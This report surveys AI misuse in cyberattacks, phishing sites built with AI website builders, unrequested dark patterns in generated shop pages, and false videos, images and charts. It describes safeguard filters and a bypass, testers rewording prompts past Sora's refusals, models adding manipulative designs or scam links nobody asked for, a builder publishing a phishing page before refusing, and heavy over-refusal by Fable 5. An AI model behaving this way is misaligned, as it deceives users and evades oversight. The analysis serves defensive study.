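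The later results show no clear jump. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as comparable to recent Claude models at refusing malicious coding requests. One promising change is that, according to Anthropic, Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns earlier in unclear cases, for instance by asking what a program is for before it starts work. The user can lie, but a truthful answer gives the model information that isn't in the code.

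### Filters and weaker models

Training a model to refuse relies on the model itself to reject harmful requests. A provider can also put a separate filter around the model, as Anthropic did when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards so that the general public can use it.

Anthropic describes its filter for cyberattacks as having two stages. First, a small detector called a probe screens the model's internal activations in all traffic. If the probe flags something suspicious, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic trained the filter mainly on long agent tasks, which it considers the main route to widespread abuse. The filter can interrupt the agent while it is still working, unlike a scan of the finished code.

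When malicious requests are rare, even a good filter of this kind is likely to stop mostly innocent people. Suppose that one coding request in 1,000 is malicious, and that a filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 99 malicious ones and 999 legitimate ones, so about ten of every eleven flagged requests are harmless. A second stage can clear some of these.

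Anthropic reduces the harm from these mistakes by sending most flagged requests to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them. A programmer who triggers the filter by accident still gets an answer, though from a weaker model. A criminal's request also goes to the weaker model, which may refuse it.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards, which also cover other subjects such as biology, trigger in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. The rate is much higher in some fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, describes tests by two independent firms. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed over about 8% of the tasks in the firm's general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

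Some of these refusals are deliberate policy. Anthropic's cyberattack filter also covers dual-use work, for which the company recommended Opus 4.8 with access through a verification programme. It acknowledged at launch that the safeguards would frustrate some users. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos, while Fable kept its safeguards for everyone else. An established security company can probably manage an application, but a student or independent researcher may find it harder to qualify, even though people outside companies also find and report flaws.

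The protection users get in return has limits. In the ExploitBench tests, the filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, so the agent had usually done some work by then. The weaker model, Opus 4.8, isn't harmless either. CyberScoop described the dual-use cyber abilities still available through it as impressive, though not unique. Anthropic claims only that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 already does.

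That claim depends on the filter working, and someone soon found a way past it. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on 1 July that the technique had prompted US export controls, and that the models had returned with a new filter that blocks it in over 99% of cases. That is a strong result against one known technique, but it is little evidence of how well the filter would block methods nobody has found yet.

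### Removing attack material from training

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model without the developer's filters. Instead of relying on filters, the developer can leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data, in the hope that the model will be less capable of attacks.

This probably can't remove the ability altogether. Much of what an attacker needs, such as understanding unfamiliar code and finding its mistakes, is ordinary programming skill. Removing that skill too would make the model much less useful to everyone.

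Legitimate users would face a different drawback here than with Fable 5. The developer blocks no subject outright, but everyone gets the less capable model, and security testers can't regain the missing ability by proving who they are. They could train the downloaded model further on attack material, but criminals could do the same.

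## Website builders used for fraud, and deceptive pages nobody requested

A phishing page imitates a trusted website to collect passwords or card numbers, and it may contain no code that looks like an attack. The form on a fake Microsoft login page works much like the form on the real one. Removing attack material from a model's training data would do little to prevent this fraud, because building the page takes only ordinary web design.

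### What a website builder supplies

Lovable and competitors such as v0, from the hosting company Vercel, can host a page as well as write its code. According to *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing*, a report by the email security company Proofpoint on fraud campaigns between February and July 2025, a free Lovable account at the time came with five prompts a day and hosting at an address ending in Lovable's name. Each prompt could describe a whole site. Anyone could copy a site made with a free account and change it with another prompt.

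| What the builder supplies | What a fraudster would otherwise need |
|---|---|
| A design, which some builders copy from a screenshot | Design skill, or a copy of the real page |
| Working code | A programmer or a ready-made kit |
| Hosting | A server, and another one after each removal |
| An address under a known company's name | An address that people and security filters trust |
| Templates that other users can copy | Time to rebuild the site for each new target |

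Fraudsters still have to bring victims to the page and turn the stolen details into money, and a builder does much less for either.

Proofpoint described a June 2025 campaign of nearly 3,500 messages that led to a fake website for the parcel company UPS, which collected personal details and card numbers. The site came from a Lovable project that anyone could copy as a template, so another fraudster could have changed the brand and redirected the stolen data with a single prompt. Lovable removed the project after Proofpoint reported it.

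A trusted address can also help a phishing page avoid detection. The security company Trend Micro tracked fake captcha pages, which imitate the tests that ask visitors to prove they are human. A person who passes the test goes on to the phishing page, but an automated scanner may detect only the test, hosted at a respectable company's address.

### What security companies have counted

Since February 2025, Proofpoint has detected tens of thousands of malicious Lovable links in email each month. Not all of these links lead to complete phishing sites. The largest campaign in the report sent hundreds of thousands of messages and affected more than 5,000 organisations, but its Lovable pages only displayed a captcha and then sent victims to Tycoon, a rented phishing kit that stole their passwords and login codes.

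Trend Micro's totals for 2025 are far smaller, with 52 fake captcha sites on Vercel, 43 on Lovable and 3 on Netlify, another hosting service. Trend Micro counted only this type of site, so its totals don't contradict the other company's. They are also a poor guide to which platform is safest, because they don't account for how many sites each one hosts.

*VibeScams* (Rubín, Kramár and Zíka, 2025) gives a broader count, from an investigation that covered 40 builders. Gen Digital, the company behind Norton antivirus software, blocked about 140,000 malicious sites between January and August 2025, or roughly 580 a day. Nearly half were ordinary phishing pages that imitated well-known logins, and about a quarter targeted cryptocurrency users. *VibeScams* describes all of these sites as AI-generated. But its examples include addresses at Webflow, Squarespace and Odoo, where people can also build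 pages without AI, so the total probably includes some handmade sites.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that website generators accounted for about 40% of the AI services that criminals misused for phishing. This figure doesn't measure how much phishing involves AI. The real phishing pages the team saw on AI website builders in 2025 were fairly crude and might not have fooled most people. Attackers used AI writing platforms mainly for hosting, and their pages there showed no clear sign of AI involvement.

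According to McCarty Carino (2026), reporting for the US radio programme *Marketplace*, the internet security company Netcraft said in 2025 that it had identified 100,000 AI-generated sites imitating almost 200 brands. Its analysts look for traces in the code, such as leftover to-do lists and emojis. Netcraft concedes in *How the Rise of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Introduced a New Phishing Shortcut* that recognising AI-made sites "is not an exact science". The clearest clue is often the free web address provided by the website builder, so an AI-made site with its own address is easy to miss.

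Netcraft also reports growing abuse. Monthly abuse reports for one platform rose from under 250 in January 2025 to over 4,000 in October. On another, attacks that used AI tools rose from about 10 a month to more than 1,500 in March 2026. Netcraft doesn't name the platforms or say how fast their legitimate use grew over the same period. A single group can also have a large effect on such figures. Netcraft's *Scam Sites at Scale* found that malicious sites with AI-written text nearly quadrupled between March and August 2024, but linked a jump in July to one criminal operation.

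Reports from later in 2026 show abuse on other services. In June, *Corporate phishing technique uses popular AI web development platform* (Davison, 2026) reported that the security company Kaspersky had found attackers using EdgeOne Pages, Tencent's service for building and hosting web applications. In November, *Hackers used Hugging Face’s AI site builder to create fake Microsoft login* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the security company Aikido had found 42 phishing pages on Spaces, the hosting service of the AI company Hugging Face. The pages imitated 28 brands, including Microsoft and PayPal. This count is small, but it separates building from hosting more clearly than most, because Aikido traced 29 of the pages to DeepSite, an AI site builder.

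### How easily builders agree to help

In April 2025, the security company Guardio tested whether AI services would help a beginner steal Microsoft passwords. Its *VibeScamming* (2025) put ChatGPT, Claude and Lovable through the same scripted conversation, which began with a direct request and later tried excuses such as security research. The testers scored each answer on whether the service complied and how useful the result would be to a fraudster, then converted the total to a scale on which 10 means highly resistant. A news report in the AI Incident Database gives the scores as 8 for ChatGPT, 4.3 for Claude and 1.8 for Lovable.

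These scores combine willingness with ability. Lovable lost points for hosting because the product automatically puts every page online. But it also built the fake login page at the first request, while ChatGPT and Claude initially refused. The page was already live when Lovable's model declined to help send the text messages or store the passwords.

This resembles the cases in which models made a forbidden tool call and then refused in their final message. Netcraft found signs of something similar in real frauds. Some phishing pages still contained the model's own warnings about phishing, which don't protect anyone if the builder publishes the page anyway.

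Guardio's test covers only one scenario, and all three services have since changed. But Netcraft's more recent trials suggest that filters remain inconsistent. Its staff easily produced working copies of a postal service's website and a streaming service's website, but never published them.

### What phishing kits could already do

Proofpoint found that emails and scripts written by language models had so far had little impact, while AI website builders were making it easier to start committing fraud. This is plausible, since a scam email is only a few sentences that anyone can copy, whereas a convincing new site used to take time and some technical knowledge. The researchers based this judgement on the attacks they saw and did not measure either effect.

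Fraudsters could already buy this help in the form of phishing kits, which are packages of software and templates for making and managing phishing sites. These kits let criminals produce convincing sites in large numbers. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) examined 1,300 kits and found that most relied on simple, well-known techniques.

They can also be cheap compared with what a fraud earns. Markovic (2026), in *Scammers use genuine Google sign-ins to sell costly, unverified AI subscriptions*, reported on more than 100 false subscription sites that used a $249 toolkit and charged up to $2,000 a year. One sale at the top price would pay for the toolkit eight times over, so its price probably deterred few people who expected to find even one victim.

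Netcraft replies that a rented kit leaves a payment trail that investigators can follow, while a free builder account may require only an email address. Builders also make it worthwhile to imitate less familiar brands. Netcraft sees more copies of login pages for staff benefits and human resources software, and McCarty Carino nearly bought hair products from a fake site for the Italian brand Davines. A kit with templates for famous brands would be less useful for these frauds.

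Phishing kits are now gaining the same abilities. Netcraft reports that the Darcula kit added AI page generation, which lets users target any brand in any language. Malwarebytes' *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026) describes BlueKit, a newer AI-powered kit. Conversely, DeHarty (2026) argues in *Steal Smarter, Not Harder* that Vercel's service combines all the components of a purchased kit in one simple interface, with a free tier and a fuller version from $20 a month.

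Some operations also began before AI builders were available. Malwarebytes' *Criminals are using AI website builders to clone major brands* (2026) traces a site that imitated the security company itself. Someone registered the address in 2019 and began adding Malwarebytes branding in 2022. A full copy of the real site, made with the AI builder v0, appeared later.

What matters is how much fraud would disappear if the builders did. A simple model of the losses from phishing sites is

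H = N × v × p × l

where N is the number of phishing sites, v the average number of visitors before a site's removal, p the share of visitors who fall for it and l the average loss per victim. The harm that builders add is the difference between H with them and H without them:

ΔH = H_with − H_without

The security companies' counts include only fraudulent sites made with website builders. If 1,000 fraudsters switch from kits to builders and make the same number of sites as before, the builder count rises but the total number of fraudulent sites stays the same.

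A report by APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing, contains a hint of such a switch. One contributor, Crane Authentication, detected less phishing with web links in the third quarter of 2025 than in the second, in the same year that reports on Netcraft's first platform rose steeply. Its detections of text-message fraud grew by nearly 35%, partly because it had improved its detection system. One company's figures can't establish that fraudsters switched, but they show why growth on one kind of platform doesn't prove that fraud as a whole has grown.

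*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) takes a more useful approach and looks for changes in the total volume of attacks that AI might explain. A change in one builder's safeguards would be a good test of whether that builder adds to the total. If it blocked most fraud and total attacks on the imitated brands then fell, the builder had probably been adding harm. If the attackers moved to phishing kits or other hosts, it had mainly been a convenience for them.

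Researchers could estimate p separately by showing builder-made and kit-made pages to volunteers in a controlled test. Companies already test their own staff in a similar way with email. According to *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, Proofpoint found that 5.8% of the millions of test emails its clients sent in one year fooled the recipient. Nobody knows the equivalent rate for emails from real criminals.

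### Deceptive designs that nobody requested

When Proofpoint's researchers tried making phishing pages themselves, the builder added its own manipulative wording to encourage visitors to interact. Models produce manipulative pages even for people who want an ordinary online shop.

A deceptive design, or dark pattern, steers people into choices that benefit a company at their expense, for instance by making a membership hard to cancel. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, tested how often models add such designs to parts of online shops. They chose 15 common components, such as a search panel, a shopping cart and a membership form, and had four models from 2025 generate each one. They did this under three sets of instructions, with six attempts each time:

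15 × 4 × 3 × 6 = 1,080 components

For each component, the model also had to explain its design and state what would make the component appear. People with a background in interaction design then labelled the deceptive designs. The analysis counted a design only if at least two of them agreed on it.

Deceptive designs appeared in 55.8% of the components, and 30.6% had two or more. The rate ranged from 46.3% for DeepSeek-V3 to 60.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it varied far more by type of component. All 72 banners for special offers contained a deceptive design, as did 95.8% of membership sign-up forms and 81.9% of cancellation pages. The rate for search panels was 5.6%.

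The most common pattern, with 226 cases, was using colour to push people towards an action. Models used red, for example, to create urgency. Another 114 cases involved missing information, such as a sign-up form that asked for an email address without explaining how the shop would use it. In 109 cases, people had to register or sign in before they could continue. Some cancellation pages only let people pause their membership.

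The researchers compared the models' deceptive designs with those Mathur and colleagues found in an earlier survey of 11,000 human-designed shopping sites. Each column gives shares of all the deceptive designs found.

| Type of deceptive design | Generated by models | Designed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Steering through appearance or hidden information | 63.2% | 5.6% |
| Forcing an extra step, such as registration | 15.3% | 0.3% |
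| Social pressure or appeals to bias, such as false urgency | 14.0% | 91.0% |
| Making an action needlessly difficult | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| Concealing or delaying information | 3.4% | 1.4% |

The table compares only the mix of methods, so it can't show whether models deceive more often than human designers. Part of the difference in that mix may come from how the researchers ran the study. They could read the models' explanations, which exposed colour choices and forced registration that are hard to recognise on the page alone. The models also produced separate components, which left less room for the customer endorsements that appear on full pages.

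The 55.8% rate also depends on a broad definition of deception. Many shoppers wouldn't feel deceived by a red button, and a real website might explain its use of personal data elsewhere on the page. The instructions also required the models to imitate real shopping sites closely, which may have led them to copy bad practices. Even under a narrower definition, a sign-up window that nobody can close is a serious fault.

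When the prompt didn't mention anyone's interests, 52.5% of components contained a deceptive design. The rate rose to 68.3% when the prompt set common business goals, such as maximising sales and reducing abandoned shopping carts. It fell to 46.7% when the prompt asked for a clear, easy-to-use design, but this smaller difference could be due to chance. A shop owner who innocently asks for a page that sells more benches is therefore more likely to get a manipulative one.

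In a second study, with six of the components and two of the models, Chen and colleagues tried three other instructions. The share of components that were deceptive was 54.2% with the original prompt, 48.6% with a plain request to avoid deception, 45.8% with a list of deceptive practices to avoid, and 38.9% with twelve rules based on human values, such as privacy and informed consent. The paper calls the human-values rules the most effective approach, but the differences between the five prompts in the comparison were not statistically significant. The improvement over the original prompt also came entirely from Gemini, whose deceptive components fell from 22 to 11 out of 36, while DeepSeek had 17 with both prompts.

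A model can also put a harmful address in a program without anyone asking for one. *Scam2Prompt*, a 2026 audit, describes a developer who reportedly lost $2,500 in November 2024 after ChatGPT included a live phishing address in an ordinary cryptocurrency trading script. This probably happens because models absorb scam websites during training and later reproduce their addresses. The audit used 1,377 requests that a programmer might naturally make and uncovered 62 scam sites missing from its starting database. Refusal training helps little here, as with prompt injection.

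### What the hosting platform can see and remove

A company that both builds and hosts a site can examine the prompt, the source code and the live page together, and it can take the page down. Outside defenders have less to examine, since an email filter may have only a link and a browser has only the page that loads.

Lovable told Proofpoint that in July 2025 it had introduced daily scans of published projects and checks that run while users write prompts. Writing for the company, Andriushchenko (2025) reported in *Lovable is where vibe coding meets security* that its system blocked about 1,000 projects a day and that staff had removed over 300 sites in the previous two weeks. Guardio, whose test had ranked Lovable last, now supplies a scanner that checks every site published on the platform. Lovable also promises in its *Phishing/Fraud Report* to act within 24 hours of confirming a reported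 violation.

These figures show that the checks catch some violations, but they don't show how many fraudulent sites still get through, which matters most. The 1,000 blocked projects include violations of more than a dozen policies, and Lovable doesn't say how many were blocked by mistake. Guardio claims that the partnership prevents millions of harmful visits but doesn't explain how it arrived at that number.

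The evidence that the protections failed is also weak. SC Media's *Illicit activity powered by Lovable website builder abuse on the rise* reported that abuse had increased despite the protections. But the campaigns it cites come from Proofpoint's report, and most of those with dates took place before the new checks began or in the same month.

Other companies have mostly responded to individual reports. After the identity company Okta found phishing pages built with v0, Vercel restricted access to them and worked with Okta on ways to report more (De la Hoz, 2025, *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites*). Netcraft gives its median takedown time as 33 minutes, which presumably excludes the time before anyone notices the site. DeHarty points out that an attacker can easily build another one. Stricter identity checks would make repeated sign-ups harder but would be somewhat less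 convenient for honest users. Unit 42 found one popular builder that published sites without verifying even an email address or a phone number.

Platforms also see less of a fraud that is spread across several services. A captcha page on Lovable can look harmless if the false login form is on another company's server, so a scanner has to follow the link to detect the fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that criminals typically combine AI with other tools. Criminals can also leave the large platforms altogether and run their own unmoderated builder using an open-source copy of v0.

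For this reason, De la Hoz recommends a defence that works wherever the page is hosted. Some sign-in methods use cryptography to tie a person's login to the real website's address, so they don't work on a copy, however convincing. Okta sells such a product, but the principle is sound. These methods protect accounts, though, and would not have helped people who typed their card numbers into the false UPS page.

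Platforms could also act against deceptive designs. They write the standing instructions for their models, so they could add rules like those that worked for Gemini, and they could check finished pages for missing close buttons or cancellation options. Lovable's listed examples of violations are malware, phishing and impersonation. A real shop's page selling a membership that customers can't cancel involves none of these, so it would probably pass.

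## False videos, images and charts

A false video or chart can do harm just by convincing the people who see it, whereas a phishing page has to get its visitor to type something in.

Pictures can mislead through fabrication or distortion. Fabrication shows an event that never happened, such as footage of an official tearing up ballots. Distortion presents true data so that readers misread it, as when a bar chart makes a small rise look large. A fact-checker can expose a fabrication by finding out whether the event took place, but checking the figures behind a distorted chart won't reveal the problem, because the figures are correct.

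### Turning false claims into video

In October 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested how readily OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 would fabricate news footage. Sora turned a short written description into a ten-second clip with sound, usually in under five minutes. Two analysts took the 20 most recent false claims from NewsGuard's database (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora*). They left out six about named public officials, because OpenAI's rules barred videos of public figures without their consent. The analysts entered each claim as a plain statement and, if Sora refused, reworded the request up to twice.

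Sora made a realistic video for 16 of the 20 claims (80%). It accepted 11 at the first attempt and refused nine, but accepted five of those after rewording. Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts, with an anchor reading out the claim. Others showed the supposed event itself, such as a Moldovan election official destroying ballots. Sora made videos for all five claims that came from Russian influence operations.

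The four claims that Sora declined concerned autism; vaccines and cancer; an attack on a British synagogue; and the US National Guard using pepper spray on left-leaning protesters. NewsGuard couldn't tell why it refused these and accepted the others. Earlier that month, three videos made with Sora had gone viral as supposed proof that police had pepper-sprayed antifa protesters, so Sora didn't consistently block such scenes. OpenAI may have tightened its filters in the meantime. One indirect description of a public figure produced a lookalike on 10 October but no longer worked a few days later.

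The 80% figure is imprecise because it rests on only 20 claims. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 58% to 92%, but they were the latest entries in one company's database. The analysts set out to obtain false videos, so the test doesn't measure how often ordinary users try to make them.

The test also included no true claims for comparison, so a generator that illustrated every description would have scored 100% even if it was no more likely to illustrate false claims than true ones. All the claims had spread within the previous three weeks, and a video model without access to the news cannot check whether such recent events took place. Many requests for invented events are also legitimate, since film-makers and satirists need them. OpenAI told NewsGuard that its policies prohibit misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud, and that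 it acts when it detects misuse. This approach allows more fiction than blocking every invented scene would, but the company may act only after people have seen the video.

### Newer generators

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) linked the decision to the amount of computing power the product used. The app closed on 26 April, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the closing date for developers who used the model in their own software. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company planned to bring it back. Google and xAI kept working on video generation in the meantime.

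NewsGuard got even more false images from Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that Google released in November 2025. In *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) tested the generator on 30 false claims about health, politics, the Middle East, well-known brands and other subjects. It illustrated all 30 on the first attempt, including nine that involved public figures. One result was a graph purporting to show that measles infections give people long-term protection against cancer. The graph counts as a fabrication because the claim behind it is false.

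For three claims, the generator added convincing details that nobody had asked for. A request for a screenshot of a news broadcast produced one with a real anchor. Another request mentioned the head of a restaurant chain without naming her, but the resulting image of a social media post included her name. The analysts inferred that the model had searched for more information to make the picture realistic.

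NewsGuard also tested voice assistants in February 2026. The figures come from Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, and the two earlier reports.

| Product | Test published | Output | False claims produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | October 2025 | Video | 80% |
| Nano Banana Pro | December 2025 | Image | 100% |
| ChatGPT Voice | February 2026 | Audio | 45% |
| Gemini Live | February 2026 | Audio | 50% |
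| Alexa+ | February 2026 | Audio | 0% |

These rates aren't a ranking, because the claims and methods differed. The Sora test, for example, left out named officials but let the analysts reword their requests. NewsGuard attributes the good result for Alexa+, Amazon's assistant, to its access to accurate news sources. This is plausible, because a product that can look up a claim doesn't depend on what its model learned in training. But Nano Banana Pro apparently used search to improve a hoax, so access to news helps only if the product checks the claim before illustrating it.

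The most recent tests concern elections. *The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, September 2026) reported that users could easily bypass the election safeguards of six popular AI models. A month later, shortly before the US midterms, the Brennan Center for Justice, a US policy institute, repeated its spring tests on six image generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) found real safety improvements at only one company.

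Chatbots did much better when the institute raised common election falsehoods in conversation, and consistently pushed back, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). This resembles the gap between chat and tool use, but only loosely, because telling a user that a rumour is false is a different task from recognising that a picture will help to spread it.

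Some of these pictures make no false claim by themselves. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes an article in *The Atlantic* about election tests in which several chatbots produced realistic photos of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox and another man holding a foreign passport. The passport photo becomes misleading when someone adds a caption about illegal voting, and the image generator may never receive that caption.

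According to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, OpenAI now stylises the election images that users request. This is milder than refusing the requests, and it presumably makes the images harder to pass off as photographs. A teacher could still illustrate a lesson on voting, but someone who wanted false evidence would get an image that looks like an illustration.

Xie, Zeng and colleagues found in *Typo* (2026) that image generators have also produced pictures containing readable, harmful text that a text model would refuse to write.

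### Whether people believe the fakes

These tests measure what generators will make. The harm also depends on whether people believe the output and whether they would have believed the same claim without it.

Fabricated videos fool some viewers. In June 2025, an eight-second clip went viral that appeared to show a TV reporter in Mexico City watching a motorcyclist fall into a flooded pothole. Annie Lab's *False* (2025) found that internet users had mistaken it for real news, even though the logo of Veo, Google's video generator, was visible in the corner. The three Sora videos of police and protesters got millions of views with their watermarks still in place, and many users appeared to think they were real.

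A label can also fail to reach later viewers. In October 2026, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) explained that a video of an enormous wave engulfing a ship wasn't real, although copies online since at least March had identified it as AI-generated. The video probably came from Seedance 2, a generator made by TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Chatbots may not help doubtful viewers much, since Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) found that three leading ones failed to recognise 78% to 95% of Sora videos without a watermark as AI-generated.

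None of this shows how many people believed the videos. View counts include people who recognised the fake, laughed at it or scrolled past, and comments come only from people who felt strongly enough to write them. Fact-checkers' archives are also unrepresentative, because fact-checkers choose claims that already look doubtful. PolitiFact's *Artificial intelligence* lists 77 rated claims, 73 of them in the two worst categories. The archive shows that people use AI images to support false reports, such as a supposed rescue of US airmen from Iran in April 2026, but it can't show how common the practice is or how often it works.

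The archive also includes a less obvious deception from March 2026, when posts cited an AI video as proof that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. The rumour probably rested on calling a recording of him fake. If so, the existence of convincing video generators helped to discredit the recording.

Some observers think people have overestimated the danger. In *'Not the AI election'*, Tuquero (2024) argues that AI did not define the 2024 US presidential campaign, although it was the first in which the public had wide access to AI generators. Early that year, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice. US regulators banned AI-generated voices in such calls within days, and sixteen states passed laws on AI.

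NewsGuard's own test gives this view some support. All 20 claims had spread before the analysts asked Sora to illustrate them, so people who spread falsehoods evidently don't need a custom video each time. The claim about a toddler in the custody of US immigration officers had circulated with a blurry, cropped photo. Text alone can also be enough. Ahmed describes an Iranian operation, which OpenAI detected in 2026, that tried to place almost 100 fabricated news stories under the names of seven invented reporters. Some were convincing enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

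But Tuquero's judgement predates Sora 2 and the other generators tested here, and Rubinson and Chomnalez thought that some of Sora's videos were more convincing than the posts that had originally spread the claims. A national election is also a crude measure of harm, because a fabricated video of a company spokesperson could hurt that company without changing any votes. Coca-Cola doesn't sponsor the Super Bowl, but one of Sora's videos showed a supposed company spokesperson announcing that it would stop doing so.

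An experiment could separate the effect of the video from the effect of the claim. Researchers would randomly show some people the claim in text alone and others the same claim with a fabricated video, then ask both groups whether they believe it. If b_text and b_video are the shares who do, the effect of adding the video is

Δb = b_video − b_text

Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the people who see the video believe the claim. If 38% would believe it from the text alone, the video has added only two percentage points. If only 10% would, it has added 30. The generator tests and the view counts don't measure either share.

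### A misleading chart with correct numbers

Suppose the garden furniture shop sold 50 benches in May and 52 in June, a rise of 4%. On a bar chart whose vertical axis starts at zero, the two bars are almost the same height. If the axis starts at 48 instead, the chart shows only the part of each bar above 48. May's bar is then 2 units tall and June's is 4, so the 4% rise looks like 100%.

| Axis starts at | Height for May | Height for June | Apparent rise |
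|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 52 | 4% |
| 40 | 10 | 12 | 20% |
| 48 | 2 | 4 | 100% |
| 49 | 1 | 3 | 200% |

The same calculation works for any two bars. Let the values be a and b, with the axis starting at m. The real relative change is (b − a)/a, while the bars suggest a change of (b − a)/(a − m). Dividing the second by the first gives the exaggeration:

E = a / (a − m)

With a = 50 and m = 48, E is 25. The result doesn't depend on b, so the chart would exaggerate a rise to 51 or 60 by the same factor.

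A fact-checker could compare both values with the shop's records and find that they match. The months and axis numbers are correct, and the title may be only "Bench sales". The chart contains no statement that sales doubled. Readers infer this from the heights of the bars, so fact-checkers have to check the design as well as the data.

An axis can start above zero without being misleading. A doctor plotting a patient's temperature has good reason to leave out everything below 35°C, because a change of one degree matters and would barely show on a full scale. Such an axis is more likely to mislead in a bar chart, because people compare the lengths of the bars.

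### What ChartAttack measured

*ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can produce misleading charts automatically. The system starts with a question about a chart, the correct answer, and a file containing the chart's data and formatting. A coding model then chooses a misleading design, changes the formatting and predicts which wrong answer a reader will give. The system allows 11 kinds of design change to bar and line charts, all of which leave the data intact.

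They then gave the honest and misleading versions to 19 models that can interpret pictures. All 19 did worse on the misleading charts, by an average of 17.2 percentage points. The losses ranged from 4.4 to 26.6 points and were generally larger for models that were better at reading charts, partly because they had more correct answers to lose. On two other sets of charts, the average losses were 11.5 and 12.3 points.

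The attack was less effective at producing a specific wrong answer than at causing errors in general. When a model had read the non-misleading chart correctly, it gave the intended wrong answer to the misleading version 11.2% of the time. About 70% of the new errors were other wrong answers.

Some designs did far more damage than others. These are the average losses on the main collection.

| Design change | Loss of accuracy (points) |
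|---|---|
| Stacking too many values in one bar | 41.5 |
| Three-dimensional bars | 30.6 |
| Axis turned upside down | 19.4 |
| Unsuitable logarithmic scale | 18.8 |
| Bars not drawn to scale | 18.8 |
| Lines where they don't suit the data | 9.0 |
| A second axis with a different scale | 1.4 |
| Poor choice of colours | None |

The 17.2-point average probably overstates the effect on ordinary charts, because the questions came from a filtered collection. The researchers kept only the cases, about 18% of the total, in which at least two of three other models read the honest chart correctly and a misleading version wrongly. Before filtering, misleading designs lowered those three models' accuracy by 10.4 points on average, and truncated axes, which leave out part of the scale, made virtually no difference.

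The language model also contributed little to the attack. On one of the 19 chart readers, ChartAttack reduced accuracy by 25.3 points, while a simple program that picked design changes at random reduced it by 22.7. ChartAttack's advantage came mainly from designs that need suitable numbers, such as where to start an axis. So anyone with ordinary plotting software could do most of this damage, although a model makes the work easier and can be used to cause a particular mistake.

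Refusal offers little protection here, because a request to change an axis looks like normal chart design. The study added a standing instruction that warned the coding model about misleading designs and told it to keep the chart faithful to the data. The attack's success rates did not change, staying at 98.8%, 90.1% and 72.7% in the three settings tested. The coding models were open-weight, with 14 and 33 billion parameters, which is fairly small by current standards, so a larger model might follow the warning better. Because the study used explicit requests for misleading charts, it doesn't show how often a model distorts a chart for someone who wants an honest one.

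### How people read misleading charts

Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues also tested 48 people, recruited online and divided equally into two groups. Everyone first answered questions about 25 honest charts. In a second round of 30 charts, the control group again saw honest versions, while the other group saw misleading ones.

| Group | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Honest charts throughout | 85.2% correct | 88.3% correct |
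| Misleading charts in the second round | 88.3% correct | 71.9% correct |

In the second round, people who saw misleading charts scored 71.9%, 16.4 points below the control group's 88.3%, and their error rate was about 2.4 times as high. After adjusting for first-round scores, education and chart type, the researchers calculated an odds ratio of 0.266 (95% confidence interval 0.197 to 0.357). Odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so the misleading charts lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 73%. The share of correct answers was about 19% lower than in the control group.

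A university degree made no detectable difference to accuracy. The study found no significant effect for truncated axes either, but only two of the 30 misleading charts had one. The analysis also appears to compare each design with three-dimensional bars, the only design missing from its list of results, so it provides little evidence about whether a truncated axis is worse than a full one.

The effect of a truncated axis may also depend on the question. ChartAttack uses questions whose answer is a number or a single word. Someone who wants to know how many benches the shop sold in June can read 52 off the axis, wherever it starts, but someone who glances at the chart to judge whether sales are booming relies on the heights of the bars.

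Other studies come closer to measuring that impression. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four pairs of charts designed by Lauer and O'Brien, who had asked people to rate what each chart showed on a scale from 1 to 6. The two charts in a pair showed the same data, so a consistent reader would rate them the same. Nineteen models gave significantly different ratings when one chart had a truncated axis, whether it used bars or lines. On average, their ratings shifted about as much as people's had. Four pairs are too few to be conclusive, but the results suggest that a truncated axis can distort readers' impressions even when they could work out the exact values.

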